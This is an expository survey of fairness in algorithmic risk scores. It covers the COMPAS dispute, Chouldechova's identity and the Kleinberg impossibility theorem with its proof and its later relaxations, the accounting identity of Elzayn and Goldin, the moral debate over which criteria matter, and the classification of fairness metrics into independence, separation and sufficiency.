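Error rates matter to defendants because courts act on the scores. Chouldechova modelled this with a simple rule under which everyone rated high risk gets the maximum penalty, t_max, and everyone else gets the minimum, t_min. People who would not reoffend get the maximum only when the tool wrongly flags them. Their average penalty is therefore t_min plus (t_max − t_min) × FPR, and the difference between Black and white defendants in this position is

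(t_max − t_min) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

Among people who do reoffend, the difference in average penalty between Black and white defendants is (t_max − t_min) times the white false negative rate minus the Black one. If the penalties were 0 and 12 months in jail, then with ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants without a new arrest would spend on average 2.6 months longer in jail than white defendants without one. Among defendants with a new arrest, the difference would be 2.4 months. These differences would arise even though the rating has nearly the same predictive value for both races.

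More serious criminal records among Black defendants do not fully explain the gap. Among people without a new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. She also applied hypothetical penalties modelled on Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines to the Broward County defendants. Black defendants would have received longer average sentences at every level of charge except the most serious, where there were too few cases to tell.

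The formulas hold for any tool used in this way, but the sentence lengths are only illustrative. The result also assumes that a high score brings a harsher penalty. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, in which case a false positive may benefit the person scored.

Chouldechova warned of a more basic problem, that the data record arrests rather than offences. According to FBI figures she cites, police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Some people counted as false positives may therefore have committed a crime without being caught. If the chance of getting caught differs by race, the measured error rates could be misleading, although the identity would still hold for the true error rates.

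### One threshold for everyone, or one for each race

In October 2016, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues explained the conflict to *Washington Post* readers in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*. They found that 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended, and that the rates were also similar at the other scores. Going beyond what the identity alone supports, they concluded that if each risk category has the same re-arrest rate for both races, the race with the higher base rate must have more of its defendants in the higher category, and therefore a higher false positive rate.

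ProPublica's counts show how large this effect can be. Across all defendants, 31 percent of those rated low risk and 61 percent of those rated higher risk had a new arrest. If these rates had applied exactly to both races, with each race's base rate unchanged, the false positive rates would have been about 53 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. The actual gap was smaller because Black defendants had somewhat higher re-arrest rates than white defendants within each risk category.

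Because the mistakes fall more heavily on Black defendants, Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggested changing what courts do with the scores, for example by replacing money bail with electronic monitoring so that a high score does less harm. They also said that COMPAS might still be biased, because Northpointe kept its formula secret and police may arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour.

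A year later, much of the same team treated the problem as one of optimisation. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) supposes that a court wants to prevent violent crime without detaining too many people. Let p now stand for a defendant's chance of committing a violent crime if released, and let c be the harm of detaining someone, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining the defendant then brings an average benefit of p − c, so the best policy is to detain everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their race. The researchers proved that if false positive rates or detention rates must be equal across races, the best policy still uses thresholds, but the thresholds generally have to differ by race.

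They then estimated the drawbacks of such policies in Broward County, using 3,377 defendants and their own risk model. Each policy detained 30 percent of defendants. The table compares three policies to one that applies a single threshold to everyone.

| What must be equal across races | Share of detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
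|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold would, however, detain 32 percent of Black defendants who do not go on to commit a violent crime, compared with 14 percent of such white defendants. The theorem about thresholds applies to any population that meets its mild assumptions, but these percentages come from one county, and there is no reason to expect the same figures elsewhere. They also count arrests for violent crime, as a proxy for the crimes themselves.

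The 2017 paper also showed that error rates can differ between groups even when their base rates are equal. In an invented example, two groups have the same average risk, but one has more people at very high risk. Applying a single threshold to both groups leads to more detentions and a higher false positive rate in that group. Chouldechova's identity allows equal error rates when base rates are equal, but it does not guarantee that a particular threshold will produce them.

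Another example in the paper weakens the case that a calibrated score must be fair. Suppose that 20 percent of both Black and white defendants reoffend, and that a court detains anyone whose risk score is above 30 percent. A dishonest designer uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores the records of white defendants and gives them all a score of 20 percent. Every score is accurate on average, so the tool passes the calibration test. Yet the court detains the Black defendants in the 40 percent group and no white defendants, however dangerous some of them are. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had no evidence that anyone had designed a tool this way on purpose, but pointed out that carelessness could have a similar effect. The test that Flores and colleagues used could not detect this kind of unfairness.

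### Men and women

Almost all of the dispute concerned race. ProPublica had also noticed that 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men, but this attracted much less attention. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), Downey repeated the whole analysis by sex, using the same 7,214 defendants and ProPublica's cutoff.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
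| Base rate | 47.3% | 35.7% |
| False positive rate | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| False negative rate | 37.1% | 39.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.5% | 51.3% |

Base rates differ almost as much between men and women as between Black and white defendants, but the error rates for men and women are nearly equal and the predictive values are far apart. For sex, COMPAS therefore nearly meets ProPublica's standard and fails Northpointe's, the reverse of the result for race. At every score, women were less likely than men to have a new arrest, and Downey estimates that women received scores 1 to 2 points higher than men with the same actual risk. In the regression that Flores and colleagues ran to test for racial bias, the odds of a new arrest were 39 percent lower for women than for men of the same race, age and score.

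Downey calculated that the cutoff would have to be about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women to give the rating the same predictive value for both sexes. The false positive rates would then be 39 percent for men and 9 percent for women, and the tool would miss 74 percent of the women who are arrested again. According to ProPublica, Northpointe sold a version of the test designed for women, but Broward County did not use it.

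## The impossibility theorem, its proof and its extensions up to 2026

Chouldechova's identity applies to tools that sort people into two classes, such as low and higher risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that, except in two special cases, a risk score cannot meet both ProPublica's standard and Northpointe's, even though it contains more information than a two-way rating. Other researchers have since found several ways to reduce the conflict, and an equation published in January 2026 gives the total unfairness that must remain.

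### Three conditions and two exceptions

The theorem concerns scores between 0 and 1 that estimate each person's probability of some outcome, such as a new arrest. Call the people who turn out to have the outcome positives, and everyone else negatives. Kleinberg and colleagues set three conditions for a score used on two groups:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who receive the score z, a share z are positives.
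- Balance for the negative class: negatives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend error rate balance from yes-or-no predictions to scores. If a tool gives only the scores 0 and 1, the average score of the negatives is the false positive rate. ProPublica in effect criticized COMPAS for lacking balance, and ProPublica's critics replied that the scores were calibrated.

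The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same base rate. If perfect prediction is possible, giving every positive a 1 and every negative a 0 meets the conditions. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score also meets them, but such a score does not distinguish between people.

The theorem assumes very little else. It holds even if the designer knows the true probability for every combination of characteristics, whether or not the scores use group membership, and even if they are assigned partly at random. It also covers a judge who estimates risks by intuition. Kleinberg and colleagues discussed COMPAS as an example but used no dataset, and they wrote that they did not intend to analyse which definitions of fairness particular datasets violate.

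Their closing example is a test that estimates each person's probability of carrying a disease that more women than men carry. Unless the test is perfect, at least one of three things must be true: its probabilities are skewed for at least one sex, non-carriers of one sex get higher average estimates than non-carriers of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher average estimates than carriers of the other.

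### The proof

Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its negatives and y the average score of its positives. If a score is calibrated, the scores in each group add up to the number of positives. For example, ten people with a score of 0.6 have a total score of 6, and six of them are positives. The average score in the whole group is therefore p. This average also equals the negatives' average and the positives' average, weighted by their shares of the group, so

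(1 − p)x + py = p, or y = 1 − x(1 − p)/p.

This is a straight line on a graph of y against x, passing through x = 0, y = 1, with a slope that depends on p. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y. If their base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and every point on them satisfies the conditions. If the base rates differ, the lines meet only at x = 0, y = 1, which is perfect prediction, with every negative scoring 0 and every positive scoring 1.

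The invented example from the first section shows what happens otherwise. The two groups had base rates of 40 and 20 percent, and each person in either group received a calibrated score of 0.1 or 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average score of negatives, x | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Average score of positives, y | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| (1 − p)x + py | 0.18 + 0.22 = 0.40 | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20 |

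Among people with the same outcome, whether positive or negative, those in group A have higher average scores than those in group B. No adjustment can remove both differences and keep the scores calibrated.

In practice, calibration is often the condition that a tool meets. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that achieving low prediction error often produces calibration too, without extra computation. A developer who aims only for accuracy will therefore tend to end up, like Northpointe, with roughly calibrated scores and unequal error rates across groups.

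*The impossibility of “fairness”* (2017) presents a related result for yes-or-no decisions. To equal error rates and equal predictive values, it adds a third standard, an equal ratio of predicted to actual cases (Thorndike's 1971 criterion). If base rates differ, an imperfect predictor can generally meet only one of the three.

### Keeping calibration and balancing one kind of error

Kleinberg and colleagues left open when a score can be calibrated and also meet just one of the balance conditions. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues answered this question in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017). They assumed that the designer already has the best available calibrated score for each group. The only way to close a gap in error between groups is then to make predictions worse for the group with the lower error.

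Their method picks some members of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. This preserves calibration, and Pleiss and colleagues proved that no other calibrated method closes the gap with fewer errors. They also proved that a calibrated score cannot equalise two different measures of error unless it is perfect.

The method can remove all information about individuals from a group's scores. In the invented example, the average score of the positives is 0.55 in group A and 0.40 in group B. To bring group A's average down to 0.40, the designer would have to give everyone in the group a score of 0.40. The gap between the negatives' average scores would then grow from 0.15 to 0.25. The designer cannot equalise the negatives' averages instead. These are 0.30 in group A and 0.15 in group B, and replacing every score in group B with the group's base rate would raise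 its average only to 0.20.

Pleiss and colleagues found both situations in real data. On Adult, they could equalise the average error for men and women with high incomes by withholding predictions for some men, but this widened the gap in error between men and women with low incomes. On the COMPAS data, they tried to equalise the average scores of Black and white defendants who were not re-arrested. This was impossible because the scores for white defendants would have had to be worse than giving each of them the base rate. They concluded that it would be most useful to improve predictions for Black defendants by using more data or more informative characteristics.

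These experiments illustrate the theorem, but whether a gap can be closed depends on the scores. A more accurate tool might have made it possible to close the gap in Broward County. Even where the method works, a court would have to accept giving informative scores to only a random subset of defendants.

### Separating the score from the decision

Courts and banks usually turn scores into decisions, and defendants may care more about errors in those decisions than about average scores. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore required the score to be calibrated but required equal error rates only for the decisions based on it. They proved that both conditions can hold with a single cutoff for everyone, even if base rates differ.

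The following invented numbers show how. Each group again has 100 people, with base rates of 40 and 20 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 people with score 0.80, 24 re-arrested | 20 people with score 0.60, 12 re-arrested |
| Not flagged | 70 people with score 0.23, 16 re-arrested | 80 people with score 0.10, 8 re-arrested |
| False positive rate | 6 of 60 = 10% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
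| False negative rate | 16 of 40 = 40% | 8 of 20 = 40% |

Every score matches the actual re-arrest rate (rounded in one case), and a cutoff of 0.5 produces equal error rates. This does not contradict the theorem, because the average scores of people who were not re-arrested are still unequal, at 0.29 and 0.15. The scores can meet both requirements because, in both groups, the cutoff is below the positive predictive value and above the re-arrest rate of unflagged people. Reich and Vijaykumar proved that these conditions on the cutoff are necessary and sufficient. More informative data make them easier to meet.

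They then applied their method to Broward County's COMPAS scores, converted to probabilities, with a cutoff of 0.54 to match ProPublica's. The adjusted scores remained calibrated, and the racial gap in error rates disappeared. ProPublica had accepted that the test's design made the disparity inevitable, but this result shows that calibration alone does not make it inevitable.

The method has drawbacks. In the invented example, flagged people have an 80 percent chance of re-arrest in group A and a 60 percent chance in group B, so predictive parity fails, as Chouldechova's identity implies it must. The adjustment is partly random, and some decisions differ from those that would maximise accuracy. The error rates are equal only at the chosen cutoff, or within a range around it if the designer allows for one.

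Reich and Vijaykumar estimated these effects for a hypothetical lender, using an American household survey. With the most accurate scores, 79.5 percent of creditworthy people with more education and 66.1 percent of those with less would get a loan. Their method made both figures 72.7 percent and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532 on their scale. Removing sensitive characteristics from the data, a common alternative, raised the loss to 0.591, and only 60.3 and 51.8 percent of creditworthy people in the two groups got loans.

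### Comparing only similar people

In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (2023), the philosopher Fabian Beigang proposes applying the criteria after matching, a statistical method that pairs members of one group with members of the other who are alike in relevant respects. Beigang argues that error rate balance and predictive parity no longer conflict when they apply to matched groups. The reason is close to the theorem's exception for equal base rates, since matched groups have the same base rate if matched people really have the same chance of the outcome.

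In *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024) matched Black and white defendants in one of ProPublica's COMPAS files by sex, age group and number of earlier offences, within a type of charge. They then added the racial gaps in true and false positive rates and subtracted the gap in positive predictive value. On Beigang's account, the result should be zero for perfectly matched groups.

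Matching reduced the difference from 0.26 to 0.13 for theft charges and from 0.28 to about 0.20 for battery charges. Black defendants still had higher false positive rates in every matched sample. Matching therefore brought the criteria closer to agreement but did not fully reconcile them, perhaps because it was too coarse or left out relevant characteristics.

Matching can also hide unfairness. If police charge Black people more readily than white people for the same behaviour, two defendants with three earlier charges each may have behaved differently. An analyst who matches them may therefore mistake an effect of policing for a similarity in behaviour. Honenberger and colleagues raise this problem themselves, and add that duplicating or deleting records to create matches can introduce new bias.

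### Why exact fairness is impossible and approximate fairness often is not

Nobody needs error rates to be equal to the last decimal place. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that small tolerances do not remove the conflict entirely. Suppose each of the three conditions holds to within a proportion ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or positives have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

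f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

This function shrinks to zero with ε, but slowly. A tolerance of 1 percent gives f = 0.105. The base rates of Black and white defendants in ProPublica's file differ by 0.12, so a score could meet the three conditions within 1 percent only if re-arrested defendants had an average score of about 0.9. A tolerance of 5 percent gives f = 0.32. The approximate theorem then no longer rules out a score that meets the conditions in Broward County, but it doesn't prove that one exists.

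*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion about tolerances for yes-or-no decisions. It found that if false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values may each differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points, many combinations of the three are possible when base rates differ by 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by 20.

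Chouldechova's identity shows that this holds for Broward County's base rates too. The hypothetical tool below keeps all three gaps within 5 points.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap | Gap for COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 59% | 5 points | 4 points |
| False negative rate | 50% | 45% | 5 points | 20 points |
| False positive rate | 29.8% | 24.8% | 5 points | 21 points |

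The exact theorem still holds, because closing any two of these gaps would widen the third. If the other two gaps were zero, for example, the false positive rates would differ by a factor of 1.63. Whether that counts as nearly fair depends partly on how many people the tool flags. False positive rates of 49 and 30 percent differ by 19 points, but rates of 4.9 and 3 percent, which have the same ratio, differ by 1.9 points and pass a test with a 5-point tolerance.

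Bell and colleagues also looked for nearly fair selections in five real datasets, including records of Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and American census responses. In 29 of the 32 combinations of outcome and protected characteristic they examined, a selection of some size met all three tolerances. When the outcome was travel time to work in New York, base rates differed by 20.6 points between racial groups, but selections of 5 to 55 percent of the people could still qualify. For a German-language exam taken by Ukrainian pupils, base rates differed by slightly less, 18.4 points between rural and urban areas, but no selection qualified. Only 11 percent of the pupils had the outcome, and Bell and colleagues found that rates far from 50 percent make nearly fair selections harder to find.

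Bell and colleagues' search used the actual outcomes to choose whom to select, so it shows that fair selections exist, but not that a model could find them with the information available before the outcomes are known. They acknowledge that finding such a model is a separate problem.

### An accounting identity for unfairness

The theorem and its relaxations leave a practical question about size. If some unfairness is unavoidable, how much is there, and what determines it? Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, gave an exact answer for scores that are calibrated in the population as a whole. This means that among all people with the score z, a share z are positives, though the share may differ between groups. Their identity is

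weighted miscalibration + weighted error imbalance = mean squared error × (group's share of positives − group's share of negatives).

Miscalibration is the difference between the two groups in the share of positives among people with the same score. Error imbalance is the difference between the groups in average score among people with the same outcome. Each difference is weighted by the share of the population with that score or outcome, multiplied by s(1 − s), where s is either group's share of those people. The weight is therefore largest where there are many people and the two groups are equally common. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative.

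The proof uses covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. Let Y be the outcome, Z the score and G group membership, coded as 1 for one group and 0 for the other.

1. Split the covariance of Y and G by score. Because the score is calibrated overall, Cov(Y, G) = weighted miscalibration + Cov(Z, G).
2. Split Cov(Z, G) by outcome. One part is the weighted error imbalance. The other comes from differences between positives and negatives in their average score and in the group's share of them.
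3. Let D be the group's share of positives minus its share of negatives, and let m be the average score of all positives minus that of all negatives. Then Cov(Y, G) = Var(Y) × D, where Var(Y) is the variance of the outcome, and the second part in step 2 is Var(Y) × D × m.
4. Miscalibration and error imbalance therefore add up to Var(Y) × (1 − m) × D. For a calibrated score, Var(Y) × (1 − m) equals the mean squared error.

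Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows. If miscalibration and imbalance are both zero, so is the right-hand side. Then either the score makes no errors or the group makes up the same share of positives as of negatives, which means base rates are equal.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". A more accurate score reduces this total. A bias-reduction method that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, and a method that lowers accuracy increases the total. Improving accuracy can conflict with a single fairness criterion but not with reducing the total, although researchers often describe fairness and accuracy as competing goals.

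Differences in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, so a score could treat one group badly among positives and the other group badly among negatives and still have a small total. The identity also does not establish which kind of unfairness is worse.

### The identity applied to COMPAS

Elzayn and Goldin also derived a version for yes-or-no ratings. It treats each rating as a score equal to the overall re-arrest rate of the people who received it. In ProPublica's counts for Black and white defendants combined, 61.9 percent of those rated higher risk and 31.8 percent of those rated low risk were re-arrested. Using these two figures as scores gives a mean squared error of 0.2262.

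Black defendants made up 66.3 percent of the people with a new arrest and 54.7 percent of those without one, a difference of 0.1163. The total is 0.2262 × 0.1163, or 0.0263. The next table breaks this total into its parts. Each gap is the rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants. The weights for the error rates include the difference between 61.9 and 31.8 percent.

| | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
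|---|---|---|---|
| Re-arrest rate among people rated higher risk | 0.038 | 0.0997 | 0.0038 |
| Re-arrest rate among people rated low risk | 0.061 | 0.1268 | 0.0078 |
| True positive rate | 0.197 | 0.0313 | 0.0062 |
| False positive rate | 0.214 | 0.0398 | 0.0085 |
| Total | | | 0.0263 |

Unequal predictive values account for 0.0116 of the total and unequal error rates for 0.0147. Northpointe's defence focused on people rated higher risk, where the gap in predictive values is small. The gap among people rated low risk contributes twice as much, since 35 percent of Black defendants in that group were arrested again, compared with 29 percent of white defendants.

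The first two rows mean that the ratings somewhat understated Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'. Correcting this without improving accuracy would move the whole 0.0263 into the error rates and widen the gap in false positive rates from 21 points to about 35. Equalizing the error rates at the same mean squared error would instead move the whole amount into the predictive values.

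Better prediction could reduce the total, but COMPAS improved prediction only a little. If everyone had received the same score, the mean squared error would have been 0.2489 and the total 0.0289, so the two-way rating reduced the total by only 9 percent.

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS, Adult and two banking datasets. They trained four kinds of model on a growing number of characteristics, and the measured total closely followed the formula. Since the formula is a theorem, this mainly confirms that estimates from samples of ordinary size are accurate enough to use. In a second experiment, existing bias-reduction tools from the software packages Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing the other. They also tended to lower accuracy, which raised the total.

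### Outcomes with more than two values

All these results assume a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin gave a counterexample showing that the impossibility need not hold for an outcome measured on a scale. In an invented illustration of their abstract example, the outcome is the share of a loan that a borrower repays, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender knows only whether each borrower will repay more than half, and predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for those who won't. One group makes up 90 percent of the borrowers who repay more than half and 10 percent of the others. Within each of these two sets of borrowers, group membership is unrelated to the exact share repaid.

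The groups' average outcomes are far apart, at 0.70 and 0.30, and the predictions are imperfect. The score is still calibrated, because in both groups borrowers with a prediction of 0.75 repay an average share of 0.75, and those with a prediction of 0.25 repay 0.25. It is also balanced, because any two borrowers who repay the same share receive the same prediction, whatever their group.

Elzayn and Goldin also found that the impossibility returns when two conditions hold. The group's share must rise steadily, fall steadily or stay level as the outcome increases, and the average prediction must never change faster than the outcome. The loan example breaks the second condition because the prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 when the amount repaid passes one half. For outcomes on a scale, greater accuracy can increase total unfairness, depending on where the remaining errors fall.

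### Which criterion matters morally

The theorem proves that certain criteria conflict, but the conflict is a moral problem only if fairness requires each criterion. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness does not require most of them. In Hedden's example, each person holds a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half.

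Suppose, with invented numbers, that one room holds 10 people whose coins land heads 90 percent of the time and 10 whose coins do so 10 percent of the time, while in a second room the chances are 60 and 40 percent. An algorithm knows each coin's chance of heads, ignores the rooms, and predicts heads for the coins that favor it. Both rooms have a base rate of 50 percent, but the expected false positive rate is 10 percent in the first and 40 percent in the second, and the positive predictive values are 90 and 60 percent. Since the algorithm uses the best possible information about every coin, it is hard to see whom it treats unfairly. Hedden concludes that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness, in which case the theorem would present no dilemma.

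In a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Viganò and colleagues replied that people are not coins. A coin's chance of landing heads is a fact about that coin, whereas a defendant's risk score is inferred from what other people with similar records did. They argue that this difference matters morally, and that fairness criteria unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people.

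Robert Long, in a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, argues that equality of false positive rates is morally irrelevant. One reason to doubt its importance is that a person's group can have a different rate depending on who else is in it. If police began arresting many low-risk Black people for trivial offences, and COMPAS correctly gave them low scores, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall. But the tool would treat everyone else as before, and the change in policing would not make anything fairer.

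The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that errors are relevant to fairness because predictive values concern what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness mainly concerns how the judge treats the defendant. *Fairness Metrics* (2020), a comparison of fairness criteria, notes her interest in the ratio of false positives to false negatives. This ratio shows the balance a decision rule strikes between harm to people who would not reoffend and the risk from people who would. In ProPublica's counts, COMPAS made about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and about 0.76 among white defendants. For Hellman, such a difference is a reason to suspect unfairness, but not proof of it.

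In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green objects to framing the problem as a choice between fairness criteria. The theorem takes the base rates and the consequences of a high score as given, and concerns only the distribution of errors at the moment of decision. Green thinks reformers should also ask why the base rates differ and, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues did, whether a high score needs to do so much harm.

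## How definitions of fairness were sorted into families, 2016 to 2021

The impossibility theorem concerns only a few criteria, but *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) counted more than twenty definitions of fairness that researchers had proposed within a few years. Papers also used different names for the same definition. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers sorted most of these definitions into three families, and this classification has lasted. The COMPAS dispute helped motivate it, but most of the work behind it used other datasets or no data.

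### The three families

The classification uses each person's group (A), score or rating (R), and outcome (Y). Two quantities are independent (⊥) if knowing one reveals nothing about the other. A vertical bar (|) means "among people with the same".

- Independence, R ⊥ A: scores have the same distribution in every group.
- Separation, R ⊥ A ∣ Y: among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group.
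- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A ∣ R: among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in every group.

The last two names come from *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook that Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan put online while they were still writing it. The table below sorts the common metrics by family, largely following the catalogue in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018).

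| Family | Metric | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Statistical parity | Share flagged |
| Separation | Error rate balance (equalized odds) | False positive and false negative rates |
| Separation | Equality of opportunity | Chance of a favourable decision among people with the favourable outcome |
| Separation | Predictive equality | False positive rate |
| Separation | Balance for the positive and negative classes | Average score of positives, and of negatives |
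| Sufficiency | Calibration within groups | Outcome rate at each score, which must also match the score |
| Sufficiency | Predictive parity | Positive predictive value |
| None | Overall accuracy equality | Share of correct predictions |
| None | Treatment equality | Ratio of false negatives to false positives |
| None | Individual fairness | Nothing, since it compares individuals |

Most of these metrics require only part of their family's condition. Predictive equality, for example, is separation applied only to people without the outcome.

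Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that the families also behave differently when an institution turns scores into decisions. If a score satisfies separation, so does any decision that applies one cutoff to it. Sufficiency can be lost at this step. Suppose the scores are calibrated and everyone above the cutoff scores either 0.6 or 0.9. If half of one group's flagged members score 0.9, 75 percent of its flagged members will have the outcome. If only a tenth of the other group's flagged members score 0.9, the figure is 63 percent, so predictive parity fails.

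Sufficiency also allows a score that ranks people in reverse order of risk. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a score equal to one minus each person's true risk. People with the same score have the same risk whatever their group, so sufficiency holds, but the safest people get the highest scores. Calibration within groups, as Kleinberg and colleagues defined it, excludes this case because the score must match the actual rate.

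### Which families conflict

Any two of the families conflict when base rates differ, with the exceptions in the right-hand column.

| Pair | Both can hold only if |
|---|---|
| Independence and sufficiency | Base rates are equal |
| Independence and separation | Base rates are equal, or the score says nothing about the outcome |
| Separation and sufficiency | Base rates are equal, or prediction is perfect |

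The last row is the impossibility theorem. The other two take a line or two each to prove for a yes-or-no outcome.

Independence and sufficiency can both hold only if the groups have equal base rates. A group's base rate is the average of the outcome rates at each score, weighted by the share of the group with that score. Independence makes those shares equal across groups, and sufficiency makes the outcome rates at each score equal.

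For independence and separation, let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and TPR its true positive rate, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags. Then

share flagged = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

If a tool has a false positive rate of 20 percent and a true positive rate of 80 percent in both groups, and the groups' base rates are 30 and 50 percent, it flags 38 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. When both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the tool can flag equal shares only if the base rates are also the same or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. In the second case, the tool is useless because it flags people with and without the outcome equally often.

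Metrics that require only part of a family's condition can sometimes be satisfied together. For example, Chouldechova's identity allows positive predictive values and false negative rates to both be equal across groups. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) set out to complement the impossibility results by identifying the largest sets of common definitions that can be satisfied together.

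### Who built the classification, and on what data

Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds and equality of opportunity because they were dissatisfied with statistical parity. A lender can satisfy statistical parity by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the approval rates match. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, but it violates statistical parity when base rates differ between groups.

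Hardt and colleagues illustrated their definitions with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The data recorded race and whether each person later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. They imagined a lender that profits from people with at least an 82 percent chance of avoiding default, and calculated its best policy under several rules.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
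| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds costs this lender much more than equality of opportunity does, because the lender must classify every group as poorly as the group for which the scores are least informative. Although the percentages hold only for these scores and this imaginary lender, the definitions apply to any yes-or-no prediction.

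Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, distinguished six kinds of fairness. The next table shows five, and the sixth, total fairness, requires all five at once. The table's numbers come from their invented example of 1,000 women and 1,500 men on parole. Half of the women and two thirds of the men fail, meaning they are arrested again.

| Kind of fairness | Measure | Women | Men |
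|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy equality | Correct predictions | 60% | 60% |
| Conditional procedure accuracy equality | False positive rate; false negative rate | 40%; 40% | 40%; 40% |
| Statistical parity | Predicted to fail | 50% | 53% |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | Correct among people predicted to fail; to succeed | 60%; 60% | 75%; 43% |
| Treatment equality | False negatives per false positive | 1 | 2 |

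The two sets of counts differ only in that twice as many men as women fail. This difference alone violates three of the five standards, but the error rates remain equal.

Berk and colleagues then used real records of 13,396 Black and 6,604 white people at arraignment, the hearing where a magistrate decides whom to release. They adjusted their model so that a prediction of no arrest for violent crime was right about equally often for both races, 93 and 94 percent of the time. The model wrongly flagged 24 percent of nonviolent Black defendants and 2 percent of nonviolent white defendants. It missed 49 percent of violent Black defendants and 93 percent of violent white defendants. The conflict ProPublica and Northpointe had argued over therefore also arose outside COMPAS.

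Verma and Rubin explained the most prominent definitions of fairness using one dataset, the 1,000 loans in German Credit. They trained a logistic regression on 90 percent of the records and asked whether the model discriminated by gender. The dataset cannot be used to answer that question because, as the statistician Ulrike Grömping showed in 2019, its published codes were wrong and one category in the column for sex and marital status contains both men and women. Verma and Rubin's numbers for men and women therefore mean little, but their explanations of the definitions are unaffected.

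Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sorted the metrics into the three families in their textbook and reused the 2003 credit scores as its case study. Mitchell and colleagues' catalogue, which appeared in a journal in 2021, used bail and lending as running examples but included no analysis of a dataset. They linked the separation family to the defendant's viewpoint and the sufficiency family to the judge's, two viewpoints that ProPublica had distinguished in its reply to Northpointe.

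### Subgroup fairness

All of these metrics compare a few broad groups, so they can miss unfairness to people who belong to two groups at once. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagined a classifier that flags all Black men and all white women, but nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it flags half of each race and half of each sex, so it satisfies statistical parity for race and for sex.

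Their remedy, subgroup fairness, applies a metric to every group g in a large collection. For statistical parity, the requirement is

(share of the population in g) × |share of g flagged − share of everyone flagged| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small tolerance. For Black women in the example, the left-hand side is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125. Multiplying by the group's size gives less weight to gaps in very small groups.

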